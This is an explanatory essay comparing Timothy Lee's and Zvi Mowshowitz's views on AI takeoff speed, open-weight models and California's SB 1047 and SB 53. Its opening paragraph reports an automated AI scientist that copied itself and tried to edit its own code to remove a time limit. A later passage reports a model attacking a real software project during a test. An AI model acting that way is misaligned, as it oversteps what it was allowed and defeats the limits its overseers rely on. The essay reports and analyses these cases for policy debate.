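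A system less restrained than Lee's science chatbot already existed in August 2024. Mowshowitz opened *AI #77* with a new paper about a fully automated AI scientist that had started copies of itself, used unexpectedly large amounts of storage and tried to edit its own code to remove a time limit. Although this falls far short of a takeover, the system tried to remove a restriction its developers had placed on it, and they had let it run code without a person approving each step.

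### Does the danger need a fast takeoff?

In his collection of reactions to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Mowshowitz noted that Lee praised the writing and the early chapters, but not that Lee liked those chapters because he thought they undermined the rest of the book. In them, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AI models through training instead of crafting them, and that nobody can predict the details of what training produces. Lee replied that living things and societies are unpredictable in the same way. He therefore doubted the book's "best wild guess" that a superintelligence would need less than a week to crack the secrets of DNA, since it would still have to run experiments. Mowshowitz is not known to have replied to Lee's review.

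He did reply at length to a different review, Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, published in Asterisk. Collier worries about superintelligent AI, but she argued that the book's case depends on a fast takeoff, which the authors barely mention, let alone defend. They say humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence. If AI improves continuously, she wrote, researchers can learn from weaker systems and will have more than one chance. She noted that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her review, had denied that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff, but she found it very hard to believe that, without some radical break, doom was certain or every attempt to prevent it must fail.

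Mowshowitz sided with Yudkowsky. He wrote that the book explicitly does not depend on a sudden explosion or on there being only one AI, and that the AI in its fictional story doesn't improve explosively. The authors asked what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, and left open whether or when anyone would. He added that steady progress so far is no evidence against an explosion later. In his view, even progress that people call slow is remarkably fast, so humanity would in effect get one chance, though with plenty of warnings beforehand.

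Collier is right that a gradual rise makes it hard to be sure people will fail, because it gives them time to notice problems and correct them. Mowshowitz is right that the danger doesn't require a sudden jump, because people could ignore the warnings, and he thinks they already are. He and Collier are closer than his reply suggests, since he also considers the authors overconfident. Mowshowitz's point also applies to Lee's view. Even if Lee is right that AI will improve gradually, people could still lose control by handing over one decision after another.

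### What had happened by late 2026

Lee's forecast about code came true in about two years. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) cited a company filing that described Anthropic's engineers as increasingly directing and reviewing the work instead of writing it line by line, which is close to the division of labour Lee expected. But the amount of code per engineer had risen to more than 45 times its 2024 level. That increase is hard to reconcile with his view that each generation of technology makes the next a little easier to create, unless writing code was never the main constraint on research.

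*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code but had not significantly sped up the company's AI progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. That supports Lee's expectation that humans would stay involved, but it leaves the objection about the last human step untested there.

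A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true if AI's help was making up for other sources of progress that had become harder to find. But if self-improvement is also bringing new models out sooner, the time between generations is getting shorter, and Lee's case for a gradual rise depends on that time staying long.

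People have also begun to delegate more than Lee described. In 2024 he wrote that every powerful AI system he could think of lacked the capacity for longer-term planning, citing ChatGPT, which started afresh with each conversation. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) described personal agents called Dots that can browse the web on their own initiative, send email and spend money through accounts the user connects. Buying groceries is still tactics in Lee's sense, and the user can disconnect the account, but an agent that acts without waiting for a request has started to choose some of its own tasks.

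The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that a model had attacked a real software project during a test. Lee's science chatbot was supposed to do no more than suggest an attack and let a person decide whether to carry it out.

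## Would SB 1047 have made AI safer, or stopped open-weight models?

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill was an attempt to settle, before a disaster, whether a developer may release an AI model that can attack a real software project, and who pays if the model does damage. That spring, Mowshowitz explained in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* that the state bill had unusual reach because most of the companies that make the most advanced models have their headquarters in California.

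### The bill in July 2024

Wiener amended the bill several times, so it matters which version each man was discussing. The version Lee described in Understanding AI in July 2024 covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of computing power worth more than $100 million. An analysis for the California State Assembly described such models as so advanced that none was yet known to exist.

A company training a covered model would have had to secure it against theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. It would also have had to write a safety plan giving "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The critical harms were:

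- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same toll from a model acting with little human oversight;
- other harms of similar gravity.

The bill would have let California's attorney general sue a company that broke these rules. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of training, with punitive damages on top. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the fine would have been at most $10 million, so a company would have had more to fear from the damages after a disaster.

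SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only copies of a model under the developer's control, a limit that an earlier amendment had made explicit, as Mowshowitz explained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. Some opponents misread the bill and thought the duty alone would end open-weight models, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Mowshowitz thought the limit gave open-weight models a free pass on a real safety problem.

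### Llama and the truck

Lee's objection was about derivative models. Meta had just released Llama 3.1, and its largest version, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That was 38% of the threshold, so the bill wouldn't have covered it, but a successor trained with about 2.7 times as much computing power would have exceeded it.

Meta trains its models to refuse to help with cyberattacks or bomb-making. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away, and Meta probably can't prevent it. Under the bill, Meta might have had to vouch for altered versions it had never seen. Lee expected Meta's lawyers, out of caution, to advise against releasing any open-weight model above the threshold.

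Lee then quoted Mowshowitz: "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." Lee had interviewed Mowshowitz for the article, so the remark probably comes from the interview, not the newsletter. Mowshowitz later wrote that Lee had quoted him fairly.

Lee answered by comparing language models to trucks. A truck maker could never certify that nobody will fill its truck with fertiliser and diesel fuel to make a bomb, but Lee thought it would be crazy to ban trucks. He thought it very plausible that people would use language models for cyberattacks, and that one attack might do more than $500 million of damage. But the same models could help defenders find weaknesses first, and might make the internet safer overall. Lee wasn't sure a court would let Meta count that benefit in its favour.

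Mowshowitz replied in his weekly post a few days later, in the longest known direct answer from either man to the other. He called Lee's article clearly the best sceptical take on the bill so far and accepted much of it. He agreed that Meta couldn't stop people from removing the safeguards and that the bill would hold it responsible when they did. He thought that was right, because releasing a model with safeguards that anyone can remove is little different from releasing it with none.

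His main correction was that Meta would have to pay for an attack using Llama only if the attorney general brought a case and persuaded a court that Meta had released the model despite an unreasonable risk. The bill also excluded harm from knowledge that was already public. Mowshowitz wrote that the truck maker in Lee's example would be responsible only if the bomb would not have worked with a different truck.

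That settles the truck example, but the case of a future Llama model is harder. The exemption applied to information that an ordinary person could get from sources other than a covered model. Meta couldn't rely on it just because a rival's covered model offered the same dangerous help, even if the attacker could easily have switched. Mowshowitz expected ordinary negligence law to fill the gap, because courts often ask whether a defendant created a new risk.

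### What the August amendments changed

Wiener amended the bill again in August, in many places along lines that the AI company Anthropic had suggested.

| Term | July 2024 | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the developer | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Large fines | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or with an imminent risk |
| When a derivative model becomes someone else's responsibility | After enough further training | After enough further training by one developer, costing over $10 million |
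| State body | Frontier Model Division | Nine-member board whose safety guidance would not bind companies |

Reasonable care, the usual standard in American negligence law, means doing what a sensible person would do in the circumstances. Mowshowitz stressed in his August *Guide to SB 1047* that this standard weighs costs against benefits. Lawyers often illustrate the idea with a formula from the judge Learned Hand, under which a company should take a precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss.

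Suppose the only effective precaution is to keep a model's weights private, which would cost society $1 billion in lost benefits. If releasing them adds a 10% chance of a $500 million cyberattack, the expected loss is $50 million and release is reasonable. If it adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a plague that kills a million people, and a court values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $10 billion and release is negligent. Lee had cases like the cyberattack in mind, while Mowshowitz was thinking of cases like the plague.

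So the new standard only partly answered Lee's doubt about the courts, because the bill's list of things for a court to consider left out the model's benefits. The list covered how good the safety plan was, whether the company followed it, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. A court could still have weighed the benefits, but the omission would have worried a cautious lawyer.

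The change to derivative models would have helped Meta even less. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million in training, so Meta would have stayed responsible for the versions that worried Lee. The new minimum would have mainly helped smaller companies, which could have adapted a large model without taking on the duties of its original developer.

### How heavy was the burden?

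Mowshowitz called the amended bill by far the best light-touch bill anyone was going to get. It would have had no direct effect on academics or nearly all startups, because they don't spend $100 million training a model. Companies would have chosen their own tests and written their own plans, but they would have had to publish the plans, with redactions, and follow them. From 2026 they would also have needed a yearly audit. Mowshowitz cited a lightly traded prediction market that gave an 81% chance of an audit being available for under $500,000, which is half a percent of the cost of the cheapest covered model.

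He also argued that existing law already required companies to take reasonable care. If Meta carelessly released a model and it caused a catastrophe, the victims could sue and would probably win. The bill mostly added transparency, since the public could read a company's plan and test results and object before anything went wrong.

This argument is hard to reconcile with his remark to Lee. If existing law already kept Meta from releasing a dangerous model, SB 1047 would have stopped very little. Mowshowitz answered that some companies were counting on getting away with it, and that published plans would make this harder. But a plaintiff could also use a published plan as evidence, which would give Meta's lawyers another reason to advise against a release that was probably fine. So even with paperwork as light as Mowshowitz said, the bill could have changed Meta's decision, as Lee said.

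### The veto

The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 to 16, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *In Support of SB 1047*. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the opposing companies and trade groups complained that it regulated how companies develop models rather than the harm people do with them.

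Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he said it was too broad and proposed a task force of researchers instead. Yet in his veto message he also faulted the bill for covering only the largest models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules that took account of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

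In his post on the veto, Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom had rejected the bill for being too narrow. Newsom would have been more likely to veto a wider bill, he wrote, and had warned of a chilling effect only weeks earlier. Mowshowitz suspected that the real reason was lobbying, worry about the industry, or presidential ambition.

Mowshowitz also looked for the bill's effect on share prices. On 17 September its odds of becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on the prediction market Polymarket, but he found no sign of this in the stock charts. Prices also didn't move much when trading opened after the veto. This is decent evidence that investors didn't expect SB 1047 to slow the AI industry as a whole. It has little bearing on Lee's complaint, because Nvidia, the chip maker whose share price Mowshowitz relied on most, sells chips whether or not its customers give their models away.

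Lee responded to the veto the next day in *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024). He granted that SB 1047 was light-touch in some ways and thought it might have succeeded if Wiener had left out open-weight models. As written, the bill came close to banning large open-weight models. His deeper objection was that Wiener should have regulated systems, the finished products that companies build around models, rather than the models themselves.

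Lee asked readers to imagine a legislator in 1984 who foresees remote-controlled bombs and hidden cameras, and so requires Intel to certify that its chips are safe. The same image sensor can go into a phone or a spy camera, so nobody can judge its safety without knowing which device it will go into. He thought the same was true of AI models. He preferred narrower questions, such as how to regulate self-driving cars or what to do about hiring software that discriminates.

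Mowshowitz called this a relatively smart version of the argument but rejected it. He wrote that once a dangerous model is public, a government can't enforce rules about its use on hackers, terrorists or rival states, let alone on an AI acting for itself. He argued that the ability to cause a catastrophe is a property of the model. He also predicted that rules about uses would grow into long lists of duties, as in the European Union, and would fall on the small companies that SB 1047 had spared. Lee partly shared that last worry.

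The chip comparison works for hiring software, where the harm depends on how an employer uses the model. It fails when the danger comes from knowledge in the model itself. An image sensor contains no instructions for building a spy camera, but a model could contain most of what someone needs to know to make a weapon, and that person has no product for a regulator to inspect.

### Takeover and misuse

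In the comments at Understanding AI, a reader argued that regulating systems is enough if AI will only ever be as dangerous as computer chips, but that governments should treat its components more like fissile material if it might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. In what appears to be his reply, Lee agreed that this was the argument. If he believed AI might be that dangerous, he wrote, "I'd probably favor something much stronger than SB 1047." But 18 months of studying the case for existential risk hadn't convinced him.

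Mowshowitz, on the other side of the debate, had made much the same point in August, when he wrote that the best reason to oppose the bill would be a belief that future AI won't cause or enable catastrophes at all.

The dispute over the bill was about misuse as well as the risk of a takeover. Another reader doubted that any company would give away a model close to human-level general intelligence, since training one might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The reader therefore thought the bill would do more against people who misuse weaker models. If North Korea altered a future Llama and ran millions of copies to attack infrastructure or develop bioweapons, the reader argued, rules about particular applications wouldn't matter.

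Lee is not known to have answered, and his doubts about an AI takeover don't help him here. He already expected people to use models for cyberattacks. His case depends on models helping defenders more than attackers. That is plausible for software, because a model that finds a flaw can often help to fix it, but less plausible for an engineered virus. Lee's physical bottlenecks would slow an attacker, who would need a laboratory and some skill, but they would also slow the defence, because vaccines need trials, factories and clinics.

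Fearing extinction doesn't automatically mean supporting SB 1047, either. In the weekly post where he answered Lee, Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic's proposal to drop enforcement before harm occurs, pointing out that a company can't pay more than it has, and can't pay anything if everyone is dead. The August amendments then removed the large fines that could be imposed before harm occurred, though the attorney general could still ask a court to make a company stop. Mowshowitz called this a big compromise but still supported the bill, mainly because it would let the public see what companies were doing.

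### The threshold in hindsight

Lee had also warned in July that the bill might be ineffective. An earlier version applied to any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, so it would have covered more models each year as training methods improved. Wiener replaced that test with the $100 million minimum. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so the new test would have let companies train steadily stronger models without any duties under the bill.

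Mowshowitz had made the same complaint when the change came in. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the price halved every two years, the same money would buy 2.9 × 10²⁶ after two years and 5.7 × 10²⁶ after four, leaving inflation aside. Better training methods would also get more ability out of each operation. Mowshowitz hoped this wouldn't matter much, because he expected the biggest models to soon cost far more than $100 million.

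Lee thought companies might learn to do without such expensive training, and at Anthropic that is largely what happened. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 1047 would not have covered those models, whatever they cost. Kaplan was writing about only one company, and about most of its models rather than all of them, but a safety law has a serious gap if it excludes some of the world's most capable models.

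Mowshowitz defended the compute test as the best proxy available. Developers can measure computing power in advance, whereas they can easily make a model fail a test of a particular ability. That is a good reason to use computing power to decide which models to examine first, but not to fix the threshold in law for years.

The same evidence weakens Lee's other warning. If a company can build a frontier model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, SB 1047 would not have applied to an open release of that model either. Lee recognized this and wrote that fans of open-weight models would welcome a toothless law. He feared a middle case, in which training costs passed $100 million but stayed low enough for Meta to keep giving its models away. The bill would have hurt open-weight models most in that case, but Kaplan's figures make that case look less likely than it did in 2024.

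### What SB 53 kept

Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it that September. It kept much of what Mowshowitz had valued in SB 1047. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and employees who raise safety concerns get legal protection. SB 53 dropped the liability for catastrophic harm, along with the responsibility for derivative models that had troubled Lee.

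Before SB 53 passed, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the industry's objections had moved from liability to needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. No exchange between Lee and Mowshowitz about SB 53 has been found.

The new law also kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the $100 million cost test. Cheaper computing therefore no longer exempts models from the law, though better training methods still do by reducing the number of operations needed. Most of the Claude models that Kaplan described would fall below the threshold.
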